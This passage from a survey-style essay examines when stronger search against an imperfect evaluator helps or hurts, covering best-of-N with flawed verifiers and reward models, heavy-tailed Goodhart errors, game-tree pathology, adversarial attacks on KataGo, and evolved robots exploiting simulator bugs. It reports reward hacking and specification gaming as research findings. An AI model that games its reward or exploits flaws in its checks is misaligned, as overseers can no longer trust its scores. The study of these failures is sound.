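A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore fail badly on hard ones without becoming any less accurate. A more capable model can counteract this by producing a higher proportion of true solutions, as long as it doesn't also get better at producing wrong ones that pass.

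For Lean proofs, f is close to zero once the statement is right. If the statement is wrong, every proof of it is a false acceptance, and neither a better kernel nor more samples will help.

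## The case that the answer depends on how scores are distributed

A third view is that what a stronger search finds depends on how often the evaluator accepts true solutions and wrong candidates, and on how highly it scores each. If the search draws independent samples from a fixed source, these quantities are enough to calculate whether more sampling will help.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

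Let p again be the proportion of candidates that are true solutions, and f the verifier's false positive rate. If the verifier accepts only a fraction t of the true solutions, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

On a single problem, the share of accepted answers that are correct is the same for any number of samples. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of incorrect ones. If 1 per cent of samples are correct, about half of the accepted answers are correct. If 0.1 per cent of samples are correct, the share falls to about 9 per cent.

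More samples do raise the chance of getting an accepted answer at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a search that draws N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. Write s for tp + f(1 − p), the chance that a single candidate passes. The chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, so the chance of returning a right answer is

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

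This probability never falls as N grows, and it levels off at tp/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. With t = 1 and f = 0.01, the formula gives these figures. The coverage columns show how often a perfect verifier would return a right answer.

| Samples | Coverage (p = 1%) | Right answer returned (p = 1%) | Coverage (p = 0.1%) | Right answer returned (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
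| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 63% | 9.1% |

Iyengar proves that an imperfect verifier lowers the search's chance of returning a right answer by at most N × f. With a small budget, the search therefore returns right answers about as often as it would with a perfect verifier, while with a large budget it hits the ceiling. When f is 1 per cent, a small budget is well under 100 samples. Even with a small budget, however, the search can return wrong answers. In the first example, a search with ten samples returns a right answer 9 per cent of the time, a wrong one 9 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. With a perfect verifier, it would have returned nothing in place of the wrong answers.

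The ceiling also limits how far search can make up for a weak model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that no number of samples will let a weak model catch up with a strong one if the weak model's answers that pass the tests are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. For example, if half of the weak model's passing answers are right, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on its first attempt will always beat it.

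Rejecting true solutions also matters when the verifier accepts some wrong ones. With p and f both at 1 per cent, a verifier that rejects half of all true solutions lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 50 to 34 per cent. Extra samples can offset the delay in finding a true solution that the verifier accepts, but they don't raise this share, because it depends on the ratio of t to f.

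Adding more judges helps only if it raises the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar compared one call to an AI judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On competition mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, so the ratio fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool, and voting made them more likely to be accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7 per cent.

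In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a more general analysis. They find that a verifier's benefit depends on t − f, known as Youden's index. If it is zero, the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the accepted answers are no better than the model's first attempt. They also find that the benefit eventually levels off, even when selection is allowed to move the output further from what the model usually writes.

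### Why the average over many problems gets worse

Over a set of problems, the share of accepted solutions that are false does rise with the number of attempts, because later acceptances come mostly from the harder problems. Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model to show how quickly this can happen, with figures they measured for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming tasks. In the model, 58 per cent of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87 per cent per attempt, and the other 42 per cent are hard, with a success rate of 13 per cent. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, 4 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63 per cent on hard ones, on every attempt. But attempts on a task stop as soon as one of its programs passes, which happens much sooner for the easy tasks.

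| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong programs among those accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| Much later | nearly 100% | 63% |

If wrong programs do no harm, further attempts are worthwhile, because the share of tasks with a right program rises from 56 per cent after one attempt to 72 per cent in the end. Over the same attempts, the share with a wrong program that passed rises from 11 to 28 per cent. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good, and the best policy is to stop after two. If it does twice as much harm, the best policy is to stop after one.

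A single problem has no such stopping point. Each accepted answer has the same expected worth, so a user should either keep sampling until something passes or not start. The stopping point appears only because the user doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard, and each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

A low pass rate is therefore a reason to doubt the answers that pass. Rao and colleagues calculate the share of accepted answers that are false as f(1 − p) divided by the overall pass rate, where p is the share of all answers that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If one answer in fifty passes on a problem, about half of the accepted answers are false. If one in a hundred passes, all of the accepted answers are false, because wrong answers alone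 would produce that many passes. This is why their human experts found more false answers on problems that had needed more attempts.

Real problem sets vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27 per cent on one set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 per cent of them at least once. The model solved only 61 per cent, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of them. False positive rates also vary, and ignoring this can make search look worse than it is. An AI judge of software patches was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones, so assuming a single rate would overstate how unreliable late acceptances are.

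### Best-of-N as a contest between top scores

When the evaluator gives scores instead of verdicts, best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring candidate. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the chance that this candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates at the top of the score range. That share can be much higher or lower than the share among all candidates that would pass. In the earlier sorting example, 91 per cent of passing edits were true repairs, but the only edits that earned 100 points made the program return an empty list.

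Yano and colleagues treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, in which the system returns whichever scores higher. If each of n answers has probability p of being right, about np are right and n(1 − p) are wrong.

With two samples, the system succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and outscores the other. This has probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, where p is the chance that a single sample is right and q is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The probability is greater than p, meaning the second sample helps, exactly when q is more than one half. The effect of the ten-thousandth sample depends instead on whether right or wrong answers have more of the extremely high scores. Combining the two conditions gives four phases.

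| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which answers have the highest extreme scores? | Typical accuracy as samples increase |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Right | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the third phase reward hacking. It causes the most trouble in practice, because someone who tests with only a few samples would conclude that more sampling helps.

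If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the means decide what happens at first and the spreads decide what happens in the end. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). As n grows, the means stay fixed while the spreads multiply a growing number. Let μc and σc describe the scores of correct answers, and μw and σw those of wrong ones. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the two highest scores draw level when μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n). Solving for n gives the turnover scale

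n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

n* depends only on the ratio of the two differences, and it is very sensitive to that ratio. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference of 0.2 between the spreads gives an n* of about 270,000 samples, and raising that difference to 0.4 lowers n* to about 23. One evaluator could therefore look safe at any practical number of samples, while another with the same gap between its average scores fails within a few dozen.

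Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover point, not the best number of samples. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-N when half of all answers are correct, the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1, and the correct answers' scores have a spread of 1.

| Samples | Wrong answers' spread 1.2 (n* ≈ 270,000) | Wrong answers' spread 1.4 (n* ≈ 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
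| 10 | 75% | 67% |
| 100 | 78% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 57% | 2% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at around 100 samples, thousands of times earlier than n*. More samples start to lower accuracy once they push the top score into a range where higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be right, which happens long before wrong answers win most of the contests. But accuracy falls very slowly, and a user who drew 10,000 samples would lose only about six points. In the second case, accuracy peaks before ten samples and then drops quickly.

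The simple formula for n* also leaves out p, the share of answers that are right. If p is only 1 per cent, n* in the first case is still 270,000, but wrong answers are so numerous that one of them usually gets the top score, whatever the budget. Best-of-N then raises accuracy from 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent at most.

### What real reward models' scores look like

Yano and colleagues checked these conditions on the samples that Brown and colleagues had released, with 10,000 answers to each problem. They used six reward models to score answers from three combinations of language model and problem set. Averaged within each combination, right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 comparisons, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16.

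In about 71 per cent of problems, right answers had the higher mean score but wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for reward hacking. In another 18 per cent, right answers had both the higher mean and the wider spread. In the remaining 11 per cent, wrong answers had the higher mean.

These figures suggest that in most cases enough sampling would eventually reduce accuracy, but overall accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples. With one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33 per cent at 32 samples to 39 per cent at 8,192. On the subset of problems where the researchers found reward hacking, it fell from 16 to 5 per cent, partly because of how they chose the subset. The overall rise is consistent with an eventual decline on most problems if the turning point on most of them lies beyond 8,192 samples, or if gains on some problems outweigh losses on others.

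The 71 per cent figure also depends on the scores being close to normally distributed, and they often failed a statistical test for normality. Whether wrong answers dominate at extreme scores depends on the shape of the far end of the distribution, and an average spread gives little information about that shape.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Values ten standard deviations above the mean occur occasionally under a heavy-tailed distribution but essentially never under a normal one.

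*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an independent error, and proves two results about the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, this average grows without bound if the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than the true value, the average instead falls back to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

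A very high score can come from a high true value or a large error. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution called Student's t with three degrees of freedom. A candidate might score 10 because it is worth 10, which happens less than once in 10^23 draws. Or it might be an ordinary candidate with an error of about 10, and errors above 10 happen about once in a thousand draws. Nearly every candidate with such a score is therefore ordinary. This is a more damaging form of the optimizer's curse, because the winner's score is too high and also gives almost no information about its quality.

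*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates how the shape of the error distribution affects best-of-N with up to 512 samples. True value rose steadily with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail. It rose and then fell with Student's t errors of between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean a heavier tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test that stops at a few hundred samples therefore can't distinguish an evaluator that is safe at every budget from one that fails later.

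Kwa and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, in which developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. If a model learns to give one answer in every thousand that wrongly scores a million, its average score rises by about 1,000, though its behaviour hardly changes and its answers are no better. Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that selecting from n samples moves the output away from the original model by only about log n. For a class of rewards that includes moderately heavy tails, this limits how far the proxy score can rise, but it doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

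Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found roughly normal scores in most of the tests, so the scores appeared to have light tails. By their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of true value.

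They give an example of how much this matters. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores candidates exactly unless their true value is between −1 and 1. Scores for these mediocre candidates have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and none has a heavy tail, but only mediocre candidates can be overrated. An exactly scored candidate reaches 6 about once in a billion draws, while a large error lifts mediocre ones that high fairly often. The highest scores all go to mediocre candidates, whose average true value is zero.

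In Yano and colleagues' contest, the answer also depends on how scores are distributed, because wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. The result can be worse than in the heavy-tailed case, where independent errors at worst reduce best-of-N to a random draw. When wrong answers dominate the extreme scores, accuracy falls towards zero. So knowing the overall shape of the scores is not enough. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes taking the top-scoring answer when tails are light and choosing more cautiously when they are heavy, but with a light tail it is safe to take the top score only if right answers reach as far into the tail as wrong ones do.

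### Searches that learn from earlier scores

All these formulas assume that the samples are independent. Repeated sampling can violate this assumption slightly, because a language model may produce nearly the same answer many times, so that a thousand samples contain far fewer than a thousand different attempts. Iyengar's formula does not account for these duplicates, so it may be inaccurate at large budgets.

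An adaptive search can find one of two equally rare candidates much sooner than the other. Suppose a candidate consists of 20 on/off settings. One combination is a true solution, and the opposite combination exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Each is about one in a million of all combinations, so random sampling is equally likely to find either first. Now suppose the score rises a little with each setting that matches the exploit, but gives no partial credit for the true solution. A search that tries flipping each setting in turn, and keeps the changes that raise the score, will reach the exploit within 20 tries, and every change it keeps will take it further from the solution. If the partial credit went to the true solution instead, the same search would reach the solution within 20 tries. The result depends on which combination the rising scores lead to, not on how rare each one is.

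Kwa and colleagues ran such a search for 1,000 rounds, using a method that works out which changes to a text are likely to raise a reward model's score. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, which means that the model would write it about once in 10^582 attempts. No practical amount of independent sampling would produce it. The gain was small, only about 1.9 points above the average score, but the method does not depend on how rare a text is.

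Guided search can also lose true solutions without finding any exploit. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares repeated sampling with a search in which a verifier ranks partial solutions after each step and only the best-ranked ones are continued. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems for which a method produces at least one correct solution, so neither method had to pick out the right answer. On the hardest problems in one mathematics set, guided search with one kind of verifier was 7 percentage points ahead when each method produced one complete solution, but 24 points behind when each produced 32. With a verifier that had not trained on problems of that difficulty, guided search went from 1 point ahead to 33 behind. The comparison favored guided search, which generated eight partial solutions for every one it continued.

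The cause was early mistakes by the verifier. If it ranks all the promising partial solutions too low, the search drops them and can only extend the bad ones that remain. In repeated sampling, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next. The pass/fail formula can't describe the guided search, because the search's chance of success at later steps depends on which partial solutions the verifier kept earlier.

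Some systems feed accepted candidates back into the generator as examples to imitate or build on. *NOVA* (2026) analyses such loops and finds that wrong candidates accepted in one round make similar ones more likely in later rounds. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong can then rise on a single problem even if the verifier stays just as accurate, whereas under independent sampling it stays constant. Keeping the generator close to its original behaviour limits this drift but does not remove wrong candidates the system has already accepted.

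## Does looking further ahead correct a flawed evaluation? Evidence from game-playing programs

The formulas for best-of-N treat each candidate as a separate draw with its own score. But the value of a move in a game depends on the opponent's reply, the answer to that reply, and so on. A game-playing program therefore scores many future positions and combines their scores before it chooses a move. Combining the scores can correct the evaluator's errors or spread them.

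Chess programs have traditionally combined the scores by minimax. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) give an example in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. A program can move to position B or position C. The opponent can then reach positions that score −5 or 2 for the program from B, and 3 or 1 from C. The opponent would choose −5 from B and 1 from C, so the program moves to C. This search looks two plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player.

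Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that in some artificial games, deeper minimax search picks worse moves. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

### How errors grow on the way up the tree

Suppose every position offers two moves and is either a win or a loss for a given player. The scoring function labels each position a win or a loss, and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If that player is to move, the effect of searching one ply depends on whether the two moves lead to wins or losses.

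| The two moves lead to | Search mislabels the position if | Error rate after one ply |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | Either label is wrong | 19% |
| A win and a loss | The win looks like a loss and the loss has the right label | 9% |
| Two wins | Both labels are wrong | 1% |

Search makes the label less reliable only in lost positions, where a single overrated move is enough to make the position look won. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that any game that both players can win contains such positions.

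The overall effect depends on how common each case is. If wins and losses are scattered at random, and the proportion of wins for the player to move is the same at every depth, 38 per cent of positions lead to two losses, 47 per cent to one win and one loss, and 15 per cent to two wins. Searching one ply ahead then raises the average error rate from 10 per cent to 11.7 per cent.

The error rate grows faster when positions offer more moves. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints his original analysis, which assumes that errors are rare. Each ply multiplies the error rate by 1.24 with two moves per position, by 1.97 with ten and by 2.82 with forty, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position. By this calculation, a chess program whose scoring function is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time would be wrong about 0.8 per cent of the time after searching two plies ahead.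 Real chess programs played better when they searched deeper, so Beal concluded that his model lacked some essential property of real games.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a related result for an infinite class of games. As the search deepens, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This happens because a deeper search is increasingly likely to give every available move the same value, so the program has to pick among them at random. This failure is milder than the worst form of overoptimisation, in which search comes to prefer bad candidates, because deep search in Nau's games ends up no worse than choosing at random.

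### Why chess mostly escapes

In matches between versions of Ken Thompson's chess program Belle, each extra ply between depths of three and nine added roughly 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 76 per cent. The computer scientist Ernst Heinz later had the program Fritz 6 play thousands of games against versions of itself that searched one ply less. The gain from an extra ply fell from 169 Elo points at a depth of six to 84 at a depth of twelve, where the deeper version could still expect to score about 62 per cent. More games ended in draws as depth increased, which suggests that the shallower version was making fewer mistakes that the deeper one could exploit.

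These matches have a blind spot. Both versions use the same scoring function, so neither is likely to exploit an error that they share.

Beal explained the success of chess programs by the tendency of neighbouring positions to have the same value. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning after most moves. In the extreme case, both moves from any position lead to the same result. Suppose the error rate is still 10 per cent. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The opponent has two winning moves in each of these positions, so one ply of search mislabels each position only 1 per cent of the time. Two plies of search therefore mislabel the lost position about 2 per cent of the time. For a won position, the figure is 3.6 per cent (0.19 × 0.19). Errors shrink because a won position offers several winning moves, and search errs only if the evaluator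 misjudges all of them.

Beal checked this idea on the chess ending of king and pawn against king, for which computers have worked out the true value of every position. With the pawn on the edge of the board, every move led to the same result in 86 per cent of positions. If values had been scattered at random, the figure would have been about 25 per cent. In his revised model, this much similarity is enough for lookahead to help, however many moves each position offers.

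A chess search also reaches checkmates and other positions whose value is certain. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) tests how much such positions matter. It uses a game that Judea Pearl invented, in which two players take turns cutting up a square board filled with ones and zeros. One player cuts vertically and the other horizontally, each time keeping one piece and discarding the rest. The horizontal player wins if the last remaining square holds a one.

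Counting the ones is a fairly accurate way to score a board, but with enough cuts and pieces, deeper search using this count chose worse moves. Abramson wrote a second scoring function that also detected some certain wins. For example, the horizontal player is sure to win a board with a complete row of ones, because they can always keep part of that row. The new function showed no pathology in any setting where the plain count had. It also helped in settings where the plain count had shown no pathology. In one of these, a player who looked ten levels ahead faced an opponent who used the same function but looked only one move ahead. The deeper-searching player won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new function.

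But more certain endings don't always favour minimax. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, another paper from the 1980s, Chi and Nau (2013) compared minimax with a rule that treats scores as independent probabilities of winning and multiplies them. They tested both on a small version of kalah, a game of capturing stones that can end early if a player has no move. Minimax did worse at search depths of two, four, six and seven. When Chi and Nau changed the game so that a player without a move missed a turn, minimax did significantly better at every depth from two to seven except four.

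Chi and Nau attribute this to how well the scoring function ranked neighbouring positions. When a lost position scored at least as well as its neighbour, the neighbour was really a win 26 per cent of the time in ordinary kalah and 23 per cent of the time without early endings. This suggests that knowing a few values for certain can't make up for a scoring function that ranks the other positions badly. The experiment doesn't show that deeper search did harm, because it compared two rules at the same depth.

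By contrast, Zuckerman and colleagues describe experiments on the king and rook against king endgame in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but the moves better, because the scoring function erred in a similar way on all the positions being compared.

Beal reports that minimax search can help even when the scores are completely random. This is likely because the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options, so the search favours positions that give the program more moves, and having more moves is an advantage in chess.

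### Three factors and how often they matter

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined these explanations in simulations and in experiments on two chess endings, kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. They found that deeper search is more likely to do harm when positions offer many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the scoring function can give only a few scores. With few scores, many moves tie and the program has to choose among them at random.

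Pathology turned out to be more common than researchers had thought. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' summary, deeper search made decisions worse in between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of the chess positions and 19.7 per cent of the puzzle positions. It helped overall in the chess endings, but it did harm throughout the game in a modified form of kalah with enough moves available. Deeper search can therefore improve decisions on average while making them worse in a minority of positions.

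Zuckerman and colleagues wrote a version of minimax that estimates the error in each value and keeps a position's direct score wherever searching further would make the value less reliable. They tested it on 5,000 games of board-splitting, with a scoring function that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. At a depth of seven, it made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than ordinary minimax. The method assumes that errors are independent, but they note that a real scoring function that is wrong about one position will probably be wrong about the positions that follow it.

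### Searches that average instead of minimaxing

Many Go programs use Monte-Carlo tree search instead of minimax. It adds positions to the tree one at a time and returns more often to moves that have scored well so far. It values each move by the average of the scores found beneath it, whereas minimax uses a single best or worst score. An exploration setting controls how much of the search goes to moves it has rarely tried.

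In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested whether Monte-Carlo tree search can also get worse when it searches more. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. Every move keeps the win at a critical rate of 0, and only one does at a rate of 1.

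The games were 50 moves deep, with 500 games for each combination of settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew the scores for won and lost positions from those the chess program Stockfish gives such positions. They then compared how often the search chose a correct first move after 10 steps and after up to 100,000.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices regardless of the exploration setting, the number of moves per position or the source of the scores. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions offered many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. More search also led minimax to worse choices in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

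Averaging can mislead even when every score is correct. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the right first move leads to a won position and the wrong one to a lost position. One ply further down, all the positions below the right move are wins, compared with half of those below the wrong move. The gap halves again with each ply, and ten plies into the game it is only 0.2 percentage points. If the search spreads its effort evenly over the tree, these deep positions dominate the averages and the two moves look almost the same. Minimax, by contrast, always finds the right move when the scores are perfect.

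Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens if the search explores widely enough. For a search of 100 steps, however, the proof requires an exploration setting of about 330, while values near 1 are usual. In the experiments, the search deteriorated at much lower settings.

They also estimated critical rates in real chess, using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the true values. Between 40 and 50 per cent of positions had a critical rate above 0.9, yet chess programs still benefit from searching deeper. One difference is that the artificial games drew each position's score separately, whereas a real scoring function tends to make similar errors on similar positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan left tests on real games to future work, so their results show that more Monte-Carlo search can do harm but don't establish that it commonly does.

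### A perfect simulator and a poor value estimate

The scoring functions in these experiments were written by hand or artificial. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) studied search with an evaluator that a program had learned from its own play. It used agents that had learned to play Atari video games at a superhuman level through Rainbow, a reinforcement learning method. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Without search, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

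Hallak and colleagues added a search that tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It ran on an exact emulator of the games, so it predicted the result of each action without error. For each sequence, the search added the rewards to the network's estimate for the final state. The agent then took the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Since it used more information than the original agent, it should have done at least as well.

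With search, the agent scored lower in many cases, sometimes as low as an agent acting at random. The drop was especially severe when the search looked only one action ahead. It then chose the same action as the original agent in 18 per cent of states in the game Breakout and 1.96 per cent in Frostbite. Random choices would have agreed more often, about 25 per cent of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6 per cent with Frostbite's eighteen. The search was systematically avoiding the actions that the agent had learned to prefer.

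A frame from Breakout shows how this happened. In this game, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling off the screen. The ball was dropping and the agent needed to move left, and its network correctly ranked that action first. But the search looked one action ahead and compared the network's estimates for the resulting states. The state after moving left had a low estimate, which was accurate because the agent was about to lose. The other states had higher estimates, so the search moved right. Those higher estimates were wrong. During training, the agent had almost always moved left in such situations, so the network had seen few examples of what follows other actions.

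The network's errors were larger for actions the agent rarely took. Hallak and colleagues measured this by comparing the network's estimate for an action with its estimate after the action was taken. The discrepancy was 1.5 times as large for other actions as for the ones the agent preferred in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

Larger errors give the unfamiliar actions an advantage. Suppose a game has four actions and the search looks two actions ahead, which gives 16 sequences. Four begin with the agent's preferred action and twelve with another. If all 16 are equally good, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, the search will overestimate the best of the four by about 1.0 on average and the best of the twelve by about 3.3. The preferred action would then have to be about 2.2 better than the others for its best sequence to score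 as high on average.

The correction subtracts this expected advantage from every sequence that doesn't begin with the preferred action. The size of this penalty depends on the number of actions, the depth of the search and the two error sizes, which the program estimates from the discrepancies it finds one action ahead. The penalty shrinks in deep searches because the game's discount factor gives distant estimates less weight and the search relies more on rewards the emulator calculates exactly.

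With the correction, search improved on the original agents in all the games tested, and scores rose steadily with depth. Looking four actions ahead often more than doubled the original score, and in BeamRider it raised the score roughly fivefold. In Asteroids, search without the correction did just as well. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by a constant they chose by trying several values, so the theory alone didn't produce the full gains. Still, the emulator and the network were unchanged, and search became useful once the correction accounted for some of the network's estimates being less reliable than others.

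### Training the evaluator on what the search finds

The errors in those networks arose because the agents had trained without search and first used it when playing. Hallak and colleagues also trained agents that used search from the beginning. When search led one of these agents to an overrated state, the agent experienced what followed and the network learned from it. These agents didn't need the correction. The table shows their scores after two days of training on the same hardware.

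| Game | Looking one action ahead | Looking four actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 385 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,644 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 345,742 |

The gains don't come entirely from better estimates, since the agents also used the deeper search while playing. But the gains show that search doesn't inevitably do harm when combined with a learned evaluator.

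DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, with a neural network as the evaluator. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. If the network overrated a position, the program would tend to play towards it and lose. Each loss became a training example that lowered the network's estimate of similar positions.

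In self-play, a stronger search can improve the evaluator by finding the errors that most affect the search's choice of moves. The rules of the game decide who has won, so the evaluator learns from actual results as well as estimates. However, self-play corrects only the errors that affect games between copies of the same program. If neither copy ever plays towards a certain kind of position, the evaluator can remain badly wrong about it.

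### An opponent that searches for the flaws

KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play, had such an error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. It got KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring from outside and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

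More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of the games when KataGo ran ten million steps of search for each move. KataGo's evaluator probably misjudges such rings in much the same way at each position until the capture is close. A search that stops before the capture compares many positions that share the error, so it cannot correct the error.

The adversary was also searching, but it learned from the results of complete games, so its evaluator was the rules of Go. Every win it found was a true solution to the problem it had been set, and it won by exploiting flaws in the evaluator that KataGo's search used to choose moves. When chess programs that search to different depths play each other, neither has trained to find the other's weaknesses, so their results are weak evidence of how a program will fare against an opponent that has.

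Later attempts to defend Go programs had limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the rings, another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Training on known examples had not taught the networks a general rule for judging whether the rings were safe.

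Looking further ahead reliably corrects a flawed evaluation when the search reaches facts, such as a checkmate, a capture or a reward from an exact emulator, in time to change the move. When it reaches none, the outcome depends largely on how errors at nearby positions are related. If the errors are independent, a search that takes the highest score tends to pick overrated positions, especially where the errors are large. An error shared by all the available moves does little harm because it cancels out. The hardest errors to correct affect every position along one line of play but not the alternatives, because looking a few moves further along that line finds the same error again.

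## Does optimisation drive robots into the places where the simulator is wrong?

The emulator in the Atari experiments reproduced the games exactly, so only the value estimates could mislead the search. Robot simulators only approximate friction, collisions and motors. Engineers still use them to test controllers, also called policies, which are the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Testing thousands of controllers on a real robot would be slow and expensive. A search that keeps the controller with the best simulated performance may keep one that works only because of the approximations.

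### Exploits in simulated physics

Karl Sims's swimmers gained speed from numerical errors, and the creatures he evolved to jump on land exploited a bug in his code for handling collisions. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature that knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way shot into the air, and evolution favoured creatures that did this.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator advanced time in longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

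In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The simulator calculated the force on the aircraft, but a force too large to store rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score. Feldt had expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once because the search reached this flaw before a true solution.

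In some similar stories, the fault lies in the scoring rule rather than the physics. Sims's first land creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over, because he had rewarded average speed over ten seconds and a falling tower moves fast.

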